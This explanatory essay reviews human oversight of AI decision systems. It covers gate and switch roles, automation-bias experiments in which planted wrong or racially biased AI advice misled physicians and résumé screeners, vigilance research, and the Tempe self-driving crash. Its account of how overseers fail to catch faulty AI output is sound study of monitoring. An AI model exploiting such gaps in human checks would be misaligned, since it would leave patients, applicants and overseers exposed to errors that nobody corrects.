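# Human oversight of data-intensive AI systems: people within the decision process and people above it

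## What does it mean to place a person within or above an AI decision process?

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which a person monitors a system's operation and output and intervenes to reduce the risks of its use. Hospitals, insurers, banks and employers rely on it where software helps decide whose scan a doctor reads first, which claim the insurer pays, who gets a loan and which applicant gets an interview. Because the activity is deliberate, a colleague who happens to spot a mistake is not providing oversight, and an organisation has to give the job to somebody and train them for it.

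An organisation can give a person one of two roles in an AI decision process. A person in an embedded role provides input that every decision requires. A person in a supervisory role stands outside a process that runs by default, and can monitor, change or stop it. These roles are usually called "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" respectively, but writers use both phrases so loosely that readers often can't tell from the name alone which role is meant.

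### From data to decision and back

A data-intensive AI system is one that bases its outputs on large, changing bodies of data about many cases, so many of its faults show only when cases are compared. Gaube and colleagues give an example from hiring, in which applicants record video answers to interview questions. One module transcribes the answers, and another, which learned from 1,000 earlier applicants, turns each transcript into a suitability score between 0 and 100 percent. Transcription is less accurate when the audio is poor, and less accurate still when the applicant's first language is not English. These errors can lower the score. A manager who opens one file with a low score sees a weak candidate, and the fault becomes visible only when someone compares scores between groups of applicants.

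Hospitals use the same kind of system on a larger scale. *From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), a review that has not been peer-reviewed, describes how laboratory results, medication orders, free-text notes, heart traces and images flow into a data warehouse. Models use these data to produce risk scores, alerts and reordered worklists, which clinicians see on their screens. For a tool that checks head scans for bleeding, the stages are roughly as follows.

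| Stage | What happens | Where a person can stand |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The developer gathers old scans and patient records | A committee checks where the data came from and which patients they cover |
| Labelling | Experts mark which scans show a bleed | An annotator supplies the marks, and a second reader can check them |
| Training | The developer fits a model to the marked scans | Engineers test the model; a hospital board reviews its accuracy by patient group |
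| Live inputs | New scans arrive from the hospital's own machines | Staff check image quality and the data feed |
| Output | The tool flags a suspected bleed and gives a probability | A radiologist compares the flag with the image |
| Action | A signed report goes out and treatment starts | The radiologist signs, and the treating doctor acts |
| Returning outcomes | Reports, corrections and later diagnoses enter the record | A safety officer compares past outputs with what happened to the patients |

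The last stage can affect the first, because the developer may later use signed reports as training labels. A radiologist who lets a wrong flag through would then also mislabel an example for the next version of the tool.

Drift is a change in the incoming data, or in what the data mean, that makes a once accurate system less accurate. A new scanner can cause drift, and so can a new coding rule that changes which patients a diagnosis code covers, even if the model stays the same. The review of hospital practice describes the checks that some health systems are building against drift: tests on incoming record data, and dashboards that track, for each unit, the number of alerts and the share that prove correct. These checks are part of an organisation's data practices, meaning how it chooses, labels, documents, logs, checks and monitors data before and during use.

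### A gate and a switch

People can stand almost anywhere along the chain, so it helps to ask how their presence affects the decision. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) answer in terms of cause and effect, considering only the period in which the system is in use. They define a person as in the loop of a given decision process if and only if no run of that process can produce an effective output without that person's contribution, and they call such a person a gate. They call a run in which nobody outside the process intervenes a default run. A person is on the loop, which they call being a switch, if every default run produces an output but the person could intervene to prevent, modify or override it, or to change the process.

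A manager can tell whether a person is within or above the decision process by asking what happens when that person goes home sick. Cases pile up if the person has to approve each one, while decisions keep going out if the person's role is to stop the system when something goes wrong. Either may do harm, since a patient with a bleed can suffer from an unread scan as well as from a misread one.

Baum and Laux distinguish two cases in which a person watches an AI system and does not intervene. If the output needs the person's endorsement before it takes effect, as with a mandatory sign-off, the person is a gate, however routine the signature has become. If the output would have gone ahead without that endorsement, the person is a supervisor, and their silence made no causal difference to that output. The watching still has value, because the person would have intervened if the output had been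 defective.

The most common intervention is the override, in which a person replaces, reverses or stops what the system has decided or is doing. Two rates measure how well a reviewer uses it. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Suppose a tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. A radiologist who corrects 30 of those 50 has a catch rate of 60%. If she also wrongly changes 19 of the 950 correct readings, her false override rate is 2%, and the hospital ends up with 39 errors instead of 50.

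### When a supervisor can act

The timing of supervision matters more when a person can intervene in a system than when the person must approve each decision. Baum and Laux distinguish supervision during operation (synchronous), afterwards (asynchronous) and in advance (anticipatory). An operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard supervises during operation and can halt a robot at once. An auditor who reads the week's logs supervises afterwards and can adjust a threshold or order retraining, but those decisions have already taken effect. Supervision in advance means setting limits on what the system may do and revising them as results come in.

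Baum and Laux give a car's emergency brake as an example of supervision in advance. The brake acts too fast for any driver to correct it in the moment, but a person who can adjust its sensitivity, perhaps within a range fixed by law, still has some control over it. They set three conditions to answer the objection that every design choice constrains later behaviour, which would make all engineers supervisors. The person must set the limits during the system's working life, set them for a particular deployment, and be able to revisit them, since a choice that nobody can revisit counts as design.

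The "working life" in that reply depends on whether one takes the view of the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, or the deployer, which uses it. A hospital's weekly audit takes place between the hospital's own rounds of use, but well within the period when the tool is in operation from the provider's point of view. Baum and Laux therefore count the audit as supervision of a running system.

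Appeals fit this scheme poorly. In *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar in Germany, the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg lists forms of human involvement, including a fresh examination after the affected person contests the result. A loan officer who reverses a refusal on appeal changes one past decision, whereas supervision afterwards, as Baum and Laux describe it, is directed at the system's future behaviour. This gap in the scheme matters for anyone who screens claims or applicants, because an appeal may be the only point at which a person looks closely at a single case.

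### Three layers in one hospital

Gaube and colleagues sort oversight by what the overseer looks at. Real-time oversight covers single outputs, systemic oversight covers patterns across many outputs, and compliance oversight covers conformity with rules and contracts. They apply all three types to a tool that analyses head CT scans for acute bleeding and marks suspect regions.

The reporting radiologist provides the real-time layer. She compares the tool's flag with the image, the patient's history and earlier scans, and she can ignore or correct the output before it reaches the treating doctor. In the systemic layer, a senior radiologist audits decisions and a clinical safety officer watches for drift. They review clusters of overrides, changes in alert rates and incident reports weekly or monthly, and again after an incident or a software update. They can have the tool recalibrated, narrow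 its use or suspend it. Compliance officers and regulators check the tool against its approved use and can demand retraining or withdraw approval.

The layers need each other's information. A radiologist may notice that the tool has begun to flag harmless calcifications, but she cannot retrain it and does not know whether her colleagues see the same thing. The safety officer can find out. The radiologist also needs information from the officer, because she could read every scan on her own list correctly and never learn that the tool misses more bleeds in one group of patients than in another.

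The layer of an intervention does not determine its timing. In the same example, a governance committee restricts the tool to certain groups of patients, which is a systemic intervention that operates in advance on every later scan.

None of these people can do much if the hospital gives them no time, no access to the logs or no authority to suspend anything. In the report by Langer and colleagues, the working group on definitions put training, design and organisational conditions in a separate category, because they are not oversight themselves but oversight cannot be effective without them. Organisational controls are the part of that category that covers the staffing, authority, incentives, separation of duties, audit and escalation around a system.

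### One person, two roles

The reporting radiologist has two roles. She uses the tool to do her work, and no report goes out without her, but she is also supposed to oversee the tool. Gaube and colleagues treat user and overseer as roles, and one person can fill either or both. Baum and Laux also allow one person to fill both, but they regard the combination as a hazard. A person who has to act for the process to function is an actor within it, with a stake in getting through the list, and may lack the distance to judge the process as a whole.

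In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe an acute form of this among users of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. The user wants the task done, but must also approve each step and foresee what it might break.

The double role also invites automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output, or its lack of an alert, despite contrary evidence. For example, a radiologist might accept a flag although the image shows nothing wrong, or miss a visible bleed after skimming a scan because the tool didn't flag it. The second error is probably harder for the radiologist to notice because there is no flag to question.

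Repeated use of a system can affect a person's judgment more deeply than single lapses do. Baum and Laux separate where a person stands in the process from whether the person's judgment is independent of the machine. They call the arrangement complementary when the person could in principle have reached the same judgment without the system, as with a judge who weighs a risk score alongside her own reading of the case. They call it hybrid when the judgment could not have had the same content without the system, as with a surgeon who sees the edges of a tumour through a computer overlay. Their most awkward example is a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care from outside the process, while the alerts go out without her. After long use she has learned to see danger in the system's terms, and even her overrides rely partly on its picture of risk, so moving a person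 from an embedded to a supervisory role does not by itself restore independence.

When nobody else is available for the job, as is often the case, Baum and Laux see two remedies. The deployer can add an independent overseer at another layer, such as the senior radiologist who audits the reports but did not sign them. Alternatively, the designers can build the system to reveal disagreement by comparing the operator's judgments with an independent benchmark. Seeded cases could serve as one such benchmark, with the hospital inserting scans that contain a known error and recording whether reviewers catch it. Baum and Laux concede that neither remedy removes the tension.

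### Older scales and looser words

Engineers had terms for describing how people and machines share work long before the current debate. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, set out ten levels of automation, from a person who does everything unaided to a computer that acts and ignores the person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The head-scan tool, for instance, automates most of the analysis and leaves the choice of treatment to people.

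The levels measure how much authority the machine has, while the gate and the switch differ in what happens when the person does not respond. Baum and Laux show this difference with levels 5 and 6, which are just one step apart on the scale. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, so an unanswered suggestion lapses. At level 6, the computer goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time, so an unanswered suggestion is carried out.

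Ben Shneiderman raises a different objection to the scale in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He argues that a single line from human control to machine autonomy makes every gain in automation look like a loss of control, and he proposes separate dimensions for control and automation so that designers can aim for a high degree of both. He also cites Sheridan's own remark that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

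"Human in the loop" has come to mean many different things. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to three sources. In aviation, the human's role was to prevent unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, it was to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, it was to supply interactions from which a model could learn. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the phrase, along with "on the loop", to people who write requirements, train models, give feedback, take part in decisions and have the power to override. *Humanwashing* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the word "loop" itself, because writers confuse a feedback loop, which returns information to a system, with a process in which somebody controls or decides something.

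That confusion can mislead a hospital. An annotator who marked bleeds on old scans two years ago was in the loop in the machine-learning sense, but she has no power over what happens to today's patient. A vendor could cite her work to say that the tool has a human in the loop. This would be true in one sense, but the hospital still would not know who can stop a wrong report.

### Is oversight always supervisory?

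Baum and Laux draw a further, more contestable conclusion from their taxonomy. They hold that oversight proper is always a supervisory role, so an overseer, in that capacity, is never a necessary link in the default chain. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts this view along with the rest of the taxonomy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), however, lists approval of each decision as one of three models of human oversight, next to monitoring for exceptions and periodic review of overall performance. It calls approval the strongest and slowest of the three, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when volumes rise.

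Baum and Laux also use rubber-stamping as their main example. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judgment is a gate but oversees nothing, so being a gate is not enough for oversight. This seems right, but it does not show that a gate can never be an overseer, just as a supervisor asleep in front of a dashboard does not show that supervisors cannot oversee.

The harder case is a reviewer who must approve each output and does so critically, such as a radiologist who reads every scan herself, compares her reading with the tool's, and corrects the report where they differ before signing it. Baum and Laux define an overseer as a person who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor operations consciously and to intervene where necessary, so as to reduce the risks substantially. The radiologist appears to meet this definition. She is excluded by their separate premise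 that oversight stands outside the decision chain, which is the point in dispute. They would answer that she holds two roles, a gate when she signs and a switch when she checks. But she does both in a single act, and she never supervises a report that would have gone out without her.

Whether the radiologist is a switch or a gate depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. If the process runs from the scan to the tool's flag, she is a switch, because the tool flags the scan and moves it up the worklist without her, but she can depart from that order. If the process runs from the scan to the signed report, she is a gate. Baum and Laux accept this dependence. In their example of a self-driving car, the same person is a gate for lane changes that need confirmation and a switch for the choice of route. But they give only examples of boundaries, with no rule for choosing one. If anyone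 may redraw the boundary at the machine's output, every reviewer who checks that output supervises something, and the claim can never be false. If the boundary has to fall at the decision that reaches the patient, the claim implies that the one person who can catch the error in time is not an overseer.

Gaube and colleagues, including Baum and Laux, seem to lean toward the opposite view. In their air traffic control example, each decision by a controller to accept or override the system's suggestion counts as an act of oversight. Assigning the acceptance to the controller's second role would reconcile the two papers, though awkwardly.

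Two common arrangements are also hard to classify. Under deferral, a rule passes chosen cases to a person and the system decides the rest. The process as a whole has no gate, because most decisions issue without a person, and no switch, because the deferred cases wait for one. Either definition applies only if the deferred and automated cases are treated as separate processes. In batch review, a person goes through a day's decisions before their release. Baum and Laux classify this reviewer as a supervisor with some delay, but if nothing can leave until the reviewer has finished and agreed, their own rule for mandatory sign-offs would make the reviewer a gate.

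The claim is more convincing as advice on how to divide the work. A radiologist who signs every report may oversee each one very well but is badly placed to notice drift, compare patient groups or suspend a tool that her own turnaround times depend on. A hospital that relies on her signature needs someone else who can do those things and who does not have to clear the worklist.

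## How well do people correct an AI system when they take part in every decision?

A radiologist who must sign every report can stop a wrong one before it reaches the patient, which a weekly audit cannot do. Defenders of this embedded role add that the person often knows things missing from the data. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests that a clinician can draw out a patient's circumstances and wishes, whereas a system works only with what somebody has recorded. The review presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. Defenders also argue that someone who has to reach a view on every case should stay more alert than someone who watches a system run.

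Doctors' organisations and employers have largely accepted this reasoning. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians both hold that AI should support a doctor's judgment, not replace it, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected job applicants without human review.

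Having a person take part in every decision helps only if that person recognises the system's wrong outputs. Researchers can test this by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how often they correct it.

### A tool that got worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI tool. The researchers controlled the tool's errors by editing its answers by hand. The tool was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken. The participants had read beforehand that the tool reached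 96% accuracy in validation.

Half the participants saw the tool's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened first, recorded their own classification and how confident they were in it, then saw the tool's answer and could change their own. The researchers expected the second procedure to help because it is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they take advice.

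As the tool became less accurate, people's accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The tool was wrong on every recording in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so the catch rate for that block was also 58%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Participants who judged before seeing the tool's answer did no better overall than those who saw it first. In the last block they did worse, with 52% right against 65%, but I wouldn't treat that gap as proof of harm because each group had only 24 people.

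 The spread of scores within each group was wide, and the difference of 12.5 points is less than two standard errors.

Judging first did give the researchers a record of what people thought before the tool influenced them. Unaided accuracy in this group stayed level across all four blocks, so the recordings had not become harder and the listeners had not tired. But in the last block, where the tool was always wrong, their final accuracy was below their unaided accuracy. Everyone who changed an answer to match the tool in that block replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that judging first, though slower, may still help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, but their experiment did not test this.

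Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned the decline unprompted, three from each group. When the researchers asked whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said it had become less reliable, and those who had judged first were no more likely to say so. Average trust in the tool slipped from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale while its accuracy fell from 90% to zero. This counts against the argument from attention, because all the participants had worked through every case, and their engagement with the heart sounds did not make them watchful of the tool.

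The participants described as "physicians" included 18 final-year medical students and only 11 experienced doctors, although experience made no difference to the results. They worked without a patient in front of them. The blocks always came in the same order, and nobody can separate the effect of the mismatched pictures from that of the wrong answers in the last block. A real tool is unlikely to fail on ten cases in a row, but a subtler fault would probably be harder to notice.

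### Do experience and training protect people?

In the earlier benchmark, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale that guides what happens to the patient next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from the publisher's press release, RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

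| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the catch rate, which rose with experience. Even so, the most experienced group, which had only five readers, missed more than half of the wrong suggestions. Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that put the category too high, which in practice could mean needless follow-up.

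The experiment had no condition in which radiologists read without suggestions. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to categorise anyway, so the AI may not account for the whole gap between the two columns. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a smaller study of brain scans, had nine readers assess 20 cases both with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. With so few readers, this is only weak evidence that extensive experience can protect a reader from the AI's false alarms.

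Training in the use of AI might provide such protection more quickly. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. In a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model. The recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for one group and no deliberate errors for the other.

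Assessors who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group given only sound advice and 73.3% in the group given some faulty advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. For the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%. Only three of the six cases in the second group had faulty advice, so these averages probably understate the damage. If the whole loss fell on those three cases, it would be about 28 points on each. Physicians were free to ignore the advice, but this did not protect them, because roughly 70% of both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

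The trial shows that physicians could still be misled by plausible errors after 20 hours of training. It does not show whether the course helped, because everyone in the trial had taken it. The trial also had no group working without AI.

### When no single recommendation is wrong

Unlike classifying a heart sound, choosing among equally good applicants has no right answer. Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington and Indiana University therefore used hiring to study a fault that exists only in a pattern of decisions. They recruited participants in the United States through an online panel, and 528 gave usable data. Each read five résumés for a job and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, depending on the participant's study group. These four were similarly qualified. The fifth lacked the qualifications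 and served as an attention check. All the candidates appeared to be men.

Every participant first chose without AI, then with simulated recommendations that varied in racial bias. The researchers took the moderate level of bias from tests of three real language models. The results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or systems analyst, were as follows.

| AI recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Probability of a majority-white choice |
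|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| Non-white candidates only | 0% | 9% |

Under moderate bias, people's choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. Under severe bias, people followed the AI slightly less closely. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, said in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." But her own figures show that people went along with the AI about 90% of the time even when it recommended only one racial group.

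Most of these participants were not recruiters, and no real applicant's job was at stake. Some were not reading closely, since participants picked the unqualified candidate in about 15% of trials, which the researchers then excluded. The design also made it easy to use the AI's advice as a tie-breaker, because there were four similar candidates for three places and following the advice led to no visible mistake on any single shortlist. But such bias would affect a hiring manager's decisions in the same way, through shortlists that are each defensible on their own.

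### Why people go along with a wrong answer

Researchers put all of this under the heading of automation bias, but several different things can produce it, and they call for different remedies.

One explanation is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees becomes the starting point and later evidence only adjusts it. Asking people to judge before they see the tool's answer should prevent this, because their own answer becomes the starting point. In the heart-sound experiment, people judged first and still moved to the tool's answer, so anchoring cannot be the whole explanation there.

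People also defer to AI systems to save effort, and they look less when the system seems to have already done the looking. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of radiologists. When the AI missed a cancer, they looked at it less often and for less time, and their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. This also happens outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and some patients received unnecessary drugs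 as a result.

A system's reputation may also make people doubt their own judgment. In the heart-sound experiment, the participants who judged first became less sure of their initial answers as the blocks went on, although those answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the advertised 96% led them to doubt their own ears instead of the tool, but call this explanation tentative. An AI can also influence people without a good reputation. In the résumé experiment, participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor still shifted their choices towards them when the bias was severe.

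*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists time limits, along with heavy workload and complex tasks, among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. The résumé and language-model experiments both set a time limit, but neither varied it, so their results don't show how much of the effect came from haste. In the heart-sound experiment, participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, and many still accepted the tool's wrong answers.

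### Is it bias, or just bad information?

Some of what researchers call automation bias in these experiments may be the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor who receives a wrong laboratory result will often make a wrong diagnosis, even without any bias towards laboratories. None of the four main experiments here compared the machine's wrong advice with the same advice given under a colleague's name, a comparison needed to show that people give special deference to machines.

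The heart-sound experiment shows how much the objection matters. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of recordings unaided and believes that the tool is right about 96%, with independent mistakes. She should then expect to disagree with the tool on about 22% of recordings, and the tool to be right in about 86% of those cases. Given this information, she should defer to the tool when they disagree. Deference in the last block may therefore have been a sensible response to a misleading accuracy figure rather than a sign of weakness.

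However, she can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop. If the tool is wrong on every recording in a block of ten, she will disagree with it on about eight. If the tool worked as advertised, she would disagree with it on eight or more in only about one block in 5,000. The participants who judged first had this evidence, but few concluded that the tool was not working as advertised. They erred more by failing to count their disagreements than by getting any single answer wrong, and a hospital could keep that count for them.

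The objection fits the physicians in Pakistan well, since a fluent but wrong argument would probably mislead them whoever wrote it. It fits the résumé experiment less well, because participants had no false information about any candidate and some followed advice they considered poor.

### Overriding good advice

People also reject advice they should have taken. Medical Economics, reporting on an essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, describes this as algorithm aversion, in which people override an algorithm even after learning it is more accurate than they are. Roughly 75% of studies on the subject found it, according to the essay, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

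The experiments on wrong advice also include cases of people overruling correct advice, though these get less notice. In the first heart-sound block, the tool was right nine times out of ten and the participants who used it scored 81%, so they must have overruled it on roughly a tenth to a fifth of the recordings it classified correctly. In the mammography study, radiologists overrode 18 to 20% of the correct suggestions, and this false override rate barely changed with experience.

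Radiologists can err by following a wrong suggestion or by departing from a correct one, and both errors count towards the result. At the rates that Dratsch and colleagues report, 40 mammograms with 12 wrong AI suggestions would lead to about 15 wrong readings from the inexperienced group, 14 from the moderately experienced and 11 or 12 from the very experienced. The very experienced readers would have roughly matched the AI's error count, and the others would have added to it. Some who departed from a correct suggestion may have simply misread the image rather than unduly distrusted the AI, but the patient is no better off in either case.

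In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial of whether GPT-4 helped physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine diagnose written cases. As Sánchez reports, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those with conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%, but the physicians gained almost nothing from having access to it, either because they did not ask it the right questions or because they did not believe its answers.

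### People, machines and both together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments to examine whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. The combination did better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but when the AI was the better of the two, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, according to a summary in Medical Economics.

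The experiments in that meta-analysis predate the latest models, and many were not about medicine. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, also cited in the *JAMA* essay, similarly found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. In the heart-sound experiment, participants with the tool also did not beat both the tool alone and unaided listeners in any of the four blocks.

Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors conclude in the *JAMA* essay that keeping doctors in the loop to correct AI errors is likely to make care worse wherever AI is consistently better. This goes further than the evidence, most of which, they concede, comes from simulated cases where the AI receives a tidy written summary and the doctor cannot examine or question anybody. Those cases therefore exclude what doctors learn from seeing patients, which is the knowledge that the case for involving them in each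 decision relies on. Two of the four authors have business interests in medical AI.

Sánchez's 2026 review finds a split by type of task. The evidence on open-ended diagnosis comes from the single GPT-4 trial, but spotting things in images has been tested in large trials with real patients. The largest, MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to either the usual reading by two radiologists or reading with AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the usual group. They also had 44% less reading work, and there was no rise in cancers that surfaced between screenings. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, doctors found precancerous growths in 55% of patients when AI marked suspicious tissue during the procedure, and in 40% without it.

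These results deserve more weight than those of a laboratory experiment with planted errors, because they measure what happens at a working tool's actual error rate. Sánchez chose his studies alone and without a systematic screening log, but this does not affect the validity of the trials themselves. However, the trials measure something different from the meta-analysis. MASAI compared radiologists with and without AI support, and no group of women had scans read by the AI alone, so the trial cannot show how many of the extra cancers detected depended on the radiologist.

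## How well do people supervise an AI system that runs without them?

The main practical argument for the supervisory role is that one person can oversee far more decisions than they could approve individually. If an insurer decides 1,000 claims a day and a person spends three minutes on each, the reviews take 50 hours a day. If the system decides by default and a supervisor checks a sample of 50 claims, the checks take two and a half hours.

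Supervisors also leave routine cases alone and step in only when something looks wrong, so they have fewer chances to turn a right answer into a wrong one than the radiologists who had to judge every mammogram. Because they have no worklist to clear, they can also consider whether the system as a whole still works. Few participants in the heart-sound experiment seem to have considered this while classifying recordings.

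These advantages are worth little if the supervisor doesn't notice when to step in. Research on industrial plants, baggage screening and cars suggests that people are bad at this and get worse as failures become rarer.

### Watching for rare failures

Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic account of the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, drawing on process plants and flight decks. She observed that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. That leaves the operator with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate and the job of checking that the automation works.

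Bainbridge calls the task of monitoring an automated system impossible. A computer that applies fully specified rules is faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following the rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But the company installed the system on the ground that it does the job better than the operator, so it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

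That claim is too strong for many AI systems. A radiologist can't retrace a neural network's calculation, but she can look at the scan. A lender eventually finds out which of its borrowers repay, although it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concludes that monitoring has to be done by automatic alarms, but then somebody must notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

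A shorter watch would not solve everything, because people also miss rare things that are in plain view. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that people search images much less accurately when the target is seldom there, as when looking for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms. In a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*).

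Some of these misses may be slips rather than failures to see the target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people respond too quickly when targets are rare, and that they catch many of their own mistakes if they can correct their last answer. It is less clear whether allowing corrections would help in a hospital. In *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* (Scientific American), one researcher estimates that breast screening misses 20 or 30% of cancers and suggests that rarity may explain about half of those misses. He adds that people have little voluntary control over the effect, so telling radiologists that the task is important won't remove it.

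The screening-game rates allow a rough calculation for an AI system, though a real supervisor's rates would differ. Suppose a tool gets 2% of 100,000 outputs wrong, and a supervisor who checks them all catches 92% of the errors. She corrects 1,840 and misses 160. Then the developer cuts the tool's error rate to 0.1%, and her catch rate drops to 27%. She now corrects 27 errors and misses 73. People affected by the decisions are better off with the improved tool, even though supervision now contributes very little. The danger is that the organisation goes on treating her as its main safeguard when she misses nearly three-quarters of the errors.

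### Taking over

A supervisor who notices trouble still has to understand it. Bainbridge describes operators of manually controlled plants who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, so that they could predict what the plant would do next and how they might have to respond. Someone who has been paying little attention to an automated plant has no such predictions when the alarm sounds, and has to act on very little information or wait.

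When a process develops a fault, the usual actions may not work. The automatic controls may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it until the process was beyond control.

Gaube and colleagues list three ways in which oversight can reduce harm, from easiest to hardest. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies the system's wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either would alone. Handover is the easiest of the three when the system signals its limit in good time and the work can wait, as when a claims system passes on a document it can't read. But on a road, the driver may have to detect the error and take over within seconds, which is harder than checking a scan.

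Bainbridge's advice depends on how fast the failure develops. If operators have several minutes to respond, they can work out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, they can gain time with responses they have practised on a realistic simulator. If a failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic, and she argues that nobody should build the plant if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

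### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The sequence below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

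| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The software detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and the pedestrian is where an attentive driver would look |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent and holds back its braking |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually |
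| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

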